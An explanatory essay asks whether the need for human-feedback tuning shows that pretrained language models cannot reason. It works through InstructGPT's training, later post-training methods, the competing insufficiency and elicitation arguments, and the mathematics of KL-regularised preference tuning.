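# Does the need for human-feedback training show that pretrained language models cannot reason?

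## How language models are pretrained and then tuned on human preferences

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large collection of documents and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its estimates are good. The assistants that people talk to have also had further training. The best-known part of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they then train the language model to score well with the second model. Pretrained models were awkward to use before this extra training, and people dispute whether that awkwardness is evidence about their capacity to reason.

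### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over the whole corpus. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens and was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

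The pretraining penalty does not measure whether a text is true, useful, or a reply to anyone. A base model, which has been pretrained but not yet tuned to act as an assistant, therefore continues documents.

A base model given only the question "What is the capital of France?" may not answer it. In an invented training corpus, a hundred documents contain that line. In 45 of them it appears on a worksheet and is followed by another question. In 30 it begins a multiple-choice item and is followed by four cities. In the other 25 somebody answers it. A model that has matched these frequencies will follow the question with another question 45% of the time and answer it 25% of the time, which are the correct probabilities for this corpus. If some of the worksheets end with an answer key, the same model does best by predicting "Paris" there. The model's response therefore depends on which kind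 of document it treats as likely, as well as on the information it holds.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of output from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When asked the purpose of a list in some code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not choose among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

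GPT-3 users learned to write prompts as the beginnings of documents. One typical prompt is a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy" that contains Alfred and Theo and breaks off at number three. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what a user wants.

### RLHF step by step

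OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained in three steps. They used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, to help with the training.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Contractors wrote answers to 12,725 training prompts. They also wrote about 11,300 of the prompts, since customers rarely sent the plain GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction. The rest came from customers of an early tuned version. The prompts were slightly less varied than the count suggests, because the researchers reused some instructions several times with different worked examples. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on this data for sixteen passes. The task was still to predict the next token, but in this small dataset a response always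 follows a request, so the model learned to follow requests with responses. It also learned the length, tone and style of these particular contractors' answers.

In the second step, contractors ranked the models' answers instead of writing their own. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to one of 33,207 prompts, most of which came from customers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the full set contains at least roughly 200,000. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network with six billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them gives the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A one-point gap means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point gap means an 88% chance.

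The reward model thus learned the preferences of a few dozen contractors who were following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. It learned them about as well as could be expected, given that any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

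The third step was reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts, with no new answers or rankings from people. For each prompt, the model generated an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from the SFT model, and OpenAI mixed in some pretraining text because without it the model got worse at several standard benchmarks. The training signal at this stage was therefore the reward model's prediction of what a contractor would like, and the model was trained on its own text instead of imitating other people's as it had in the first step.

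Very little of this training was designed to teach reasoning. When the contractors sorted the customer prompts by use, 46% asked for open-ended writing and another 11% for brainstorming. None of their ten categories was for mathematics, logic or proof. The tuning also took little computation: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Together, the two stages used under 2% as much computation as pretraining, yet the contractors preferred the tuned model's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

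### Other ways of tuning

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and it now includes methods that use different kinds of training data. SFT uses finished answers, while preference tuning uses judgements about which answer is better. Two ways of doing preference tuning are RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes DPO as a supervised classification task in which the language model trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

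DPO is simpler, but it usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs that may look nothing like what the model now writes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the scores apply to the model's current answers. It uses an existing reward model and takes only the prompts from an existing preference dataset. People had compared answers earlier to make such a reward model possible, but nobody did so for Rufus-Air, so training described as using human feedback can depend on human judgments quite indirectly. The recipe also leaves complicated instruction-following prompts out of this stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer had met all the constraints.

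Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a program's check instead of human preferences. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. In 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy illustrated the difference with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on who won the game. If DeepMind had used RLHF, people would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions by feel, and AlphaGo would have trained to reach positions that looked good to them. Karpathy thought the obstacle for language was the lack of an objective score for things like a summary or a joke.

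That obstacle remains for jokes, but developers have since built the checks for mathematics, code and many office tasks. The two kinds of reward are not always clearly distinct in practice, and some reinforcement learning runs mix problems that have a checkable answer with prompts that have none.

Rewarding a model for correct answers can improve its reasoning directly, whereas rewarding it for answers that people like does so only to the extent that people notice and prefer good reasoning. Evidence about one kind of training therefore does not necessarily apply to the other, though people often call both "tuning" or "RL".

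### Mid-training, and tuning that is no longer small

Introductions still tend to describe three stages of training. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, lists pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference-based alignment as the common pipeline of the leading models. That was a fair description of InstructGPT, but developers have since added another stage in the middle.

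Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The term has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, reportedly, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) survey the published recipes in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* and find that the text includes code, mathematics, synthetic textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses and, increasingly, worked chains of reasoning.

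Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens. They deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces" (step-by-step reasoning written out before an answer) in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. After one more phase on long documents, they released the result as the base model. The K2-Horizon developers went further, mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens that included records of software agents at work, in the same chat format that the finished assistant uses. They had already included some SFT-style data in pretraining.

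So a base model from 2026 has probably been trained on a great many questions followed by answers, and would be less likely than GPT-3 to answer a question about France with one about Spain. Such a model has still learned from text prediction alone, in the sense that predicting text was its only training objective. But it has had help from text beyond what people happened to put on the internet, so its successes are weaker evidence of what ordinary text can teach. Comparisons are easier to interpret when they use older base models, or recent ones whose makers publish their data.

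Post-training has also grown. InstructGPT's entire post-training took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first version took about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. They then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. By their figures, that extension alone took around 4,700 processor-days, about a tenth of the roughly 43,000 used for the base model.

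Supervised training has grown even more. InstructGPT's sixteen passes covered roughly 90 million tokens, while the supervised fine-tuning stage for the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 330 billion. Five separate reinforcement learning runs preceded that stage, on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. A verifier scored the outcomes in each run, and the developers then merged the five resulting models into one. No step in this sequence has people compare answers. It is therefore doubtful that an assistant strictly needs its own round of human preferences, although synthetic text from preference-tuned models could pass on some of the effect.

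The leading closed developers publish less, but their accounts fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reviews behaviour in reinforcement learning environments and mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the three areas of work behind the model. OpenAI's safety documentation for the same model describes alignment measures that begin with the make-up of the pretraining data and extend to grading during reinforcement learning. "Tuning", which in 2022 meant a few tens of thousands of prompts, can in 2026 mean long RLVR runs and preference tuning together, with some of the groundwork laid before post-training starts.

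### Two claims about what tuning shows

It is easy to confuse three questions about a base model: whether it has an ability, how easily anyone can get it to use that ability, and how far the ability extends beyond familiar problems. The insufficiency claim is that the need for preference tuning shows that text prediction alone does not produce usable general reasoning. The elicitation view is that tuning gets a model to use abilities it already has and adds few new ones.

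OpenAI took the second position when it released InstructGPT. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it suggested that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out through prompting. The procedure used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, so OpenAI thought it could not have taught the model much.

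## The inference from needing tuning to lacking reasoning

People on both sides accept that GPT-3 was hard to use and that InstructGPT was much easier. They disagree about why. A base model's habit of following a question with more questions is weak support for the insufficiency claim, since that could be a matter of format. The claim is stronger when it concerns problems that take reasoning:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict text.
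2. A model with usable general reasoning would apply it to the problems people bring, including unfamiliar ones.
3. Base models do this unreliably, even when the prompt makes the task clear, and they do it much better after preference tuning.
4. The best explanation of the improvement is that preference tuning adds something that pretraining did not supply.

Therefore, text prediction alone does not produce usable general reasoning.

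The inference depends mostly on the claim that tuning adds reasoning the pretrained model lacked. But a model would also improve if tuning only changed how often it used reasoning it already had.

### The case that prediction is not enough

Some of the best support for the claim comes from cognitive science. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things. It draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, and the ability to keep track of a situation and work out what other people think.

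In humans, language and reasoning are separate abilities. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic, work through logic problems or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess despite having lost nearly all their language. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence of thought, and Mahowald and colleagues add that a model's failures in reasoning are equally weak evidence that it lacks command of language.

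They find that word prediction produces formal competence without special tuning. One model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86% on a test of English grammar, where people score 89%. Functional competence was less consistent. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 did badly at arithmetic with long numbers. They conclude that the prediction objective alone "appears insufficient" for functional competence. They also warn that models reported to succeed at tasks such as inferring what a character in a story believes have often been fine-tuned.

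That warning applies to failures as well. OpenAI had put GPT-4 through RLHF, so its trouble with long numbers is a failure of a tuned model and counts at least as much against the idea that preference tuning supplies reasoning. The evidence from the brain shows that language and reasoning can exist separately, but it leaves open whether training on text can produce both. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because people put a great deal of their knowledge and reasoning into words, and they say they do not consider it out of reach. Their judgement is weaker than the insufficiency claim. They hold that prediction had not reliably produced these abilities by 2024 and that separate mechanisms for language and thought would probably help.

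In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that most text on the internet records the results of reasoning and leaves out the steps. A model can memorise "3 × 4 = 12" if it reads it often enough, but it has a better chance of learning to multiply if it reads "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12". Training a model to predict such text might therefore leave it in what they call a local minimum, a state that small changes cannot improve even though much better ones exist. Later reinforcement learning may not get it out, because developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained state.

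Han and colleagues propose to do better by training language models on rewards from the outset, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while AlphaZero began with random play, learned only from the results of games against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. A language model choosing at random among some 40,000 tokens would almost never find a correct solution, so they would begin with small artificial tasks and move to language later. They support the proposal with experiments on Go, vector problems and obscure programming languages.

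Han and colleagues' argument is unusual support for the insufficiency claim. If they are right, preference tuning of a pretrained model does not produce general reasoning either, so they cannot cite the success of RLHF as evidence for the claim. Much of their complaint is about the training text rather than prediction. Developers now include worked reasoning in mid-training, and by Han and colleagues' account, predicting that kind of text should teach a model more. They acknowledge that reward-based pretraining would be expensive and that skills from artificial tasks might not transfer to language.

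### The case that tuning unlocks what is there

The elicitation view has premises of its own:

1. Predicting text well requires a model to learn some of the processes that produced the text, and reasoning is one of them.
2. A base model uses what it has learned only where the document so far makes that likely.
3. Preference tuning involves too little training to teach much reasoning.

Therefore, the improvement after tuning comes mostly from more frequent use of existing abilities.

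An early finding at OpenAI illustrates how prediction can produce an ability that nobody trained for. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) recounts how Alec Radford trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews and found it had also learned to tell happy reviews from angry ones. Happy and angry customers write differently, so the mood of a review helps predict its next character. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, concluded more generally that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees. He thinks these models compute statistics over the "fossilized" remains of human language and lack the models of the world that understanding requires.

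Radford's result does not show which of them is correct. It shows that useful abilities can arise from prediction, but recognizing the sentiment of a review is far easier to learn than a method of proof. Sutskever's principle is also about predicting *well*, and a model may get most of its accuracy from shallower patterns.

For the third premise, OpenAI pointed out that InstructGPT's tuning was small compared with GPT-3's pretraining. The contractors' rankings also held little information. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so one ranking holds at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,207 rankings had covered nine answers, they would have held at most about 77 kilobytes in total.

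This is a good argument that the rankings did not teach GPT-3 many facts, but it is weaker about reasoning, because a general method can be short. The rules of long division fit on one page, and a student who learns them can do problems that no amount of memorised answers would cover. The small size of the tuning makes it unlikely that InstructGPT learned a great deal from it, but it may have learned a little that mattered. The argument also dates from 2022 and does not apply to models whose post-training takes far more computation.

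### How much the need for tuning shows

One way to measure the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update the odds of the hypothesis after the observation, one multiplies them by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 hardly changes them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model without general reasoning would have a 0.99 probability of needing tuning before people found it useful, and that a base model with general reasoning would have a 0.95 probability. Learning that a model needs tuning would then multiply the odds that it lacks general reasoning by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would end at about 51%.

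The result depends almost entirely on the 0.95, the assumed probability that a model that can reason would still need tuning. Someone who puts that probability at 0.5 should go from 50% to 66% confidence that the model cannot reason, and someone who puts it at 0.1 should go to 91%. The two sides probably disagree mainly about this probability, though they seldom state it as a number.

Seeing that more base models need tuning adds little evidence that they lack reasoning. At a ratio of 1.04, it would take 54 independent observations to raise the probability from 50% to 90%, and base models are far from independent. They share an objective and learn from similar text, so if one of them needs tuning for reasons unrelated to reasoning, the others probably do too. Finding a base model that made a good assistant without tuning would have been far more informative. On the same figures, it would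 have lowered the probability that the model lacked reasoning from 50% to about 17%.

The insufficiency claim may still be true. Its strongest form also cites base models failing at reasoning problems when the prompt makes the task clear. A model that could reason would fail like that much less than 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is higher wherever researchers find such failures. If a capable predictor would nearly always need tuning, the need for tuning is almost worthless as evidence on its own.

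### Why a capable predictor would need tuning anyway

There are good reasons to think that a model able to reason would still need tuning. A model can get better at predicting webpages without getting better at the task its users have in mind, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned". Unreasonable answers may therefore mean that the model isn't good enough yet, or that it is solving a problem other than the one people want solved. Levine describes both possibilities in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*.

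GPT-3's sillier answers are hard to interpret for this reason. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a mock-spiritual dialogue about the flavour of the awakened mind, which is not a bad continuation of the question. InstructGPT replied in the voice of a helpful assistant that some experts believe the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT's reply as a mistake because the model accepted a false premise. They also caution that such samples do not fully reflect GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it to act as a question-answerer.

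A base model imitates weak writers as well as strong ones. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 60% of replies on a hypothetical forum say 10 cents and 40% say 5, a model that matches those frequencies has an average training penalty of 0.67. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and the popular one 1% has an average penalty of 2.77. Training on this forum would therefore push a model away from the right answer even if it could work it out, whereas training on a textbook's answer key would push it towards 5 cents. The best predictor of both texts would be able to solve the puzzle but would still often answer 10 cents on the forum.

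Part of the need for reinforcement learning may come from the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) set it out at greater length. The people who write answers for fine-tuning do not know which facts the model has learned. Schulman uses the example of a question about the genre of Star Wars. If the model learned the answer in pretraining, fine-tuning on that question teaches it to give answers it has already learned. If the next question asks for the title of the Han Solo film and the model never learned it, fine-tuning teaches it to answer confidently anyway, and the better it generalises from questions of this second kind, the more it makes things up.

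Reinforcement learning avoids some of this because the model writes its own answers and gets low scores for wrong ones. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a middling one for declining to answer and a heavy penalty for a wrong one. With illustrative rewards of 1, 0 and −3, answering scores better on average than declining only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. In practice, as Schulman acknowledged, RLHF rewards what people find convincing, and they may lack the information to check a claim.

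If this account is right, a model could need RLHF because it has knowledge that demonstrations teach it to misuse. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) later tested part of this account in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They tuned Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions, varying how many of the facts were new to the model. It learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it got worse at recalling old ones. After brief tuning on new facts alone, it still correctly answered 96% of the questions it had consistently got right before tuning, but this fell to 56% after 50 passes over the same data.

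The damage is real, but learning to bluff may not be its main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models the countries of up to a million invented places. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 percentage points. When the names were random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points. The models had learned the same number of unfamiliar facts in both cases, so a general habit of asserting things does not easily explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues think that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names. But they measured accuracy only on questions that the model could answer beforehand. Schulman and Goldberg were at least as worried about questions that it never could answer, and their argument still seems plausible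 for those.

### Four meanings of "usable"

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who can multiply will still make mistakes when tired. Mahowald and colleagues use "competence" more loosely, because the two are often hard to separate in people and in models. Concluding that a pretrained model cannot reason because it needs tuning means inferring a lack of competence from poor performance, and that inference is only as strong as the grounds for ruling out other causes of the poor performance.

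The distinction can also become an excuse, because if people blame every failure on performance, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. To avoid this, they have to say what they would accept as a demonstration of the ability, and the word "usable" in the insufficiency claim is compatible with at least four different answers.

If "cannot reason" means that a model fails to reason when asked a plain question, the claim is largely true of GPT-3. But the cause has little to do with reasoning, since GPT-3 also failed to write a story when asked for one.

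With a good prompt or sampling method, people leave the model's parameters unchanged and change only the text they give it or how they choose among its outputs. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions being followed, the figure fell to 71%. Prompting closed some of the gap but left much of it, although the contractors were judging overall quality, not reasoning.

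Estimates of what a model can do without tuning can depend heavily on how thoroughly it is tested. Gekhman and colleagues asked untuned PaLM 2 each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 16 others. The most likely answer was consistently correct for 24% of the questions and correct with only some prompts for another 23%. For 17%, the correct answer appeared only among the samples, and for the remaining 36% it never appeared. PaLM 2 therefore knew 24% of these facts if knowing means consistently giving the correct answer as the most likely one, or 64% if it means producing that answer at least once. The looser definition suits questions whose answers are hard to guess, but on a four-option multiple-choice test, a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 160 tries.

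*After slight tuning.* The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning mostly selects a format and style. For facts, Gekhman and colleagues found roughly what the elicitation view predicts. They tested PaLM 2 on questions it had answered correctly with only some prompts. Its accuracy reached 70% after brief tuning on other questions of that kind, compared with 60% after tuning on questions it always got right. On questions it had never got right, accuracy stayed at about 1% either way. The result could differ for reasoning, because a model might learn a method from a few examples, whereas it can't deduce who founded one company from the founders of others.

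If a model can do a task only after extensive training, it is misleading to say that the base model had the ability. Han and colleagues cite work in which researchers took a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, and left its internal weights random. They trained only the layers that handle its vocabulary, and it could then do modular arithmetic and match brackets. Success after training therefore does not prove that pretraining supplied the skill. A fairer test would be to give the same training to a network with little or no pretraining and compare the results.

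There is no sharp line between slight and extensive tuning, and the amount of computation is only a rough guide. Whether the tuning examples contain the reasoning seems more important. A thousand worked proofs contain it, while a thousand examples that only show a model where to put its answer do not. The insufficiency claim is most interesting if it means that models still cannot reason generally when given good prompts and tuning that teaches only format.

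### Observations that would favour each side

In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) called instruction following a new capability and asked how it develops. Another user, Jozdien, replied that base GPT-3 could already follow instructions if the prompt laid them out as questions and answers. In Jozdien's view, the model uses the prompt to infer what kind of writer to imitate, and tuning makes it much easier to get the model to imitate some writers. A base model can write film scripts, for example, but it needs more context first.

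rpglover64 proposed some experiments. One is to take an answer from the tuned model and search for a prompt that makes the base model give the same answer. The search needs limits, since a long enough prompt could simply contain the answer. Another is to save copies of a model throughout its tuning and try each of them on new instructions. Adapted to reasoning, these ideas and the four meanings of "usable" suggest several tests.

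| Test | Would favour the insufficiency claim | Would favour the elicitation view |
|---|---|---|
| Give the base model a prompt that calls for a careful solution | It does little better than guessing | It solves nearly as many problems as the tuned model |
| Sample many answers to problems that are hard to guess | No correct answers appear for problems the tuned model solves | Correct answers appear, but less often |
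| Tune briefly on examples that show format and no reasoning | The gap in reasoning remains | Most of the gap closes |
| Test copies saved during tuning | Reasoning keeps improving long after the model has learned to respond to requests | Reasoning improves as soon as the model responds to requests |
| Change the rules of familiar problems | Only the tuned model still succeeds | Both models succeed about equally often |

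These results should be much stronger evidence for or against reasoning than the need for tuning is, because each test rules out at least one way a base model could fail despite being able to reason.

A third possible outcome of the test with changed rules is that both models fail. Preference tuning would then have added no general reasoning, as the elicitation view holds, but text prediction would not have produced any either. The conclusion of the insufficiency claim could therefore be true even if the need for tuning is no evidence for it.

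## What the mathematics of preference tuning permits

The ideal result of the reinforcement learning step of RLHF is the starting model's own answers, with the high-scoring ones made more probable. This fits the elicitation view well, but the same mathematics allows an answer's probability to increase so much that it would be misleading to say the model already had the ability.

### The objective and its solution

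RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer y, p(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to find the p that maximises

J(p) = average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

The average is over answers sampled from the tuned model. KL(p, p₀), the KL divergence, is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat of divergence from the starting model. At β = 0.1, an extra nat is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

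Without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer.

To solve for the optimum, first combine the two averages into one:

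J(p) = −β × average of ln[ p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The expression p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(p) = β ln Z − β × KL(p, q). The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so q is the tuned model that maximizes J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is also the basic justification for variational inference, a standard statistical method for approximating probability distributions.

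In the ideal result, two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If the starting model gives one correct proof ten times as often as another, so does the tuned model. An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

### Tuning as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of each answer, and q is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then q is the distribution of texts the starting model would write, given that they are inoffensive.

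This is the best mathematical support for the elicitation view, since a Bayesian update only shifts belief among possibilities that the prior already includes. Korbak and colleagues add that people can approximate the same posterior without further training, most simply by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable answers.

The Bayesian account of RLHF has acknowledged limits. It does not yet explain why average reward in experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The ideal posterior may also be a distribution that no setting of the network's parameters can produce.

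### Starting from 2% and from one in a trillion

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal result then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the starting model is right 2% of the time, its odds are 1 to 49. Raising its success rate to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, means multiplying the odds by 441, which takes a β of about 0.164. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2 nats

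If the starting model is right one time in a trillion, raising its accuracy to 90% means multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 9 trillion. The divergence is then about 24.5 nats, and β has to be about 0.034.

By these measures, the second change is not much more extreme than the first. Its divergence is less than eight times as large, and its β is about five times smaller. Over a proof of 1,000 tokens, 24.5 nats is only about 0.025 nats per token. A low measured divergence therefore does not show that the starting model could find the answer in practice.

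The two cases differ greatly in training. A model that is right 2% of the time needs 50 tries on average to produce a correct answer. If a model is right one time in a trillion, a run that samples 100 million answers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the estimated direction of improvement is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. The optimum exists in both cases, but in the second, training would practically never move the model towards it.

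Filtering has the same problem. To reproduce the first optimum without training, someone could sample from the starting model, keep every correct answer and keep each wrong one with a probability of 1 in 441. About 90% of the kept answers would be correct, and each would take about 45 samples to get. If the starting model were correct only once in a trillion samples, reaching 90% by filtering would take about 900 billion samples for each answer kept.

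Filtering also requires someone to check every answer, whereas people use a tuned model on new problems without a checker. To do well on those problems, the model must somehow distinguish good answers from bad ones by itself. It may have learned to do this in pretraining or in tuning. The solution for q is the same either way, because it takes the reward for every answer as given.

### "Already in the distribution"

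Language models give every string of tokens some probability. An untrained model that chose evenly among 250,000 tokens, the vocabulary of the largest K2-Horizon model, would produce any particular 100-token proof about once in 10⁵⁴⁰ tries. If a non-zero probability were enough for an ability to be "already there", this model could already prove every theorem that has a short proof. The elicitation view is therefore only interesting if it sets a minimum probability for counting an ability as present.

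*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes that a model has "effective" support for a solution if it produces the solution often enough for people to find it with a feasible number of samples. This definition is sensible, but it makes whether a model has support for a solution depend on the sampling budget. Finite sampling also can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

Qu's own experiment illustrates the difficulty. Qu trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three models did each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that required combining the operations, even with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning then left two models at zero but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to an average success rate of 48%.

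The training logs suggest why. Before the reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. The 9,600 failures on the test problems could not rule out successes this rare, because they were compatible with an average success rate as high as 0.03%. Gemma learned a new ability if having one means succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, but it may have had the ability all along if once in a hundred thousand is enough.

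### How practical training differs from the ideal

The solution describes the tuned model relative to the model used in the penalty, which is often not the base model. Ouyang and colleagues penalised InstructGPT for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the mathematics does not limit what the earlier fine-tuning added to GPT-3. They also mixed in pretraining text, which adds another term to the objective and changes its optimum.

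Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty on divergence often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen level. The penalty can raise the reward model's score at the same divergence, but it doesn't improve the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

Some developers drop the penalty. The ideal model then gives only the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were at the start. Others keep the penalty but periodically reset it to measure change from the latest version of the model. Ten rounds at β = 1.64, each multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.84, raise those odds by a factor of 441, the same as a single round at β = 0.164. A strict limit on each round can therefore still allow a large change overall.

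### How much information the human rankings carry

The earlier limit of 77 kilobytes (about 613,000 bits) on the information in the contractors' rankings assumed that each ranking covered nine answers. If each had covered only four, the limit would be 19 kilobytes. If contractors could mark answers as tied, as they could in OpenAI's final evaluations, the limit for nine answers would rise to about 94 kilobytes.

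Much of the information in the rankings is noise. If two contractors agree 73% of the time on which of two answers is better, and either answer is equally likely to win, one contractor's choice provides only about 0.16 bits about the other's. The model may have learned more from the written demonstrations than from the rankings. The average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report imply roughly 555,000 tokens of demonstrations, or about 1.1 million bits at an illustrative two bits per token.

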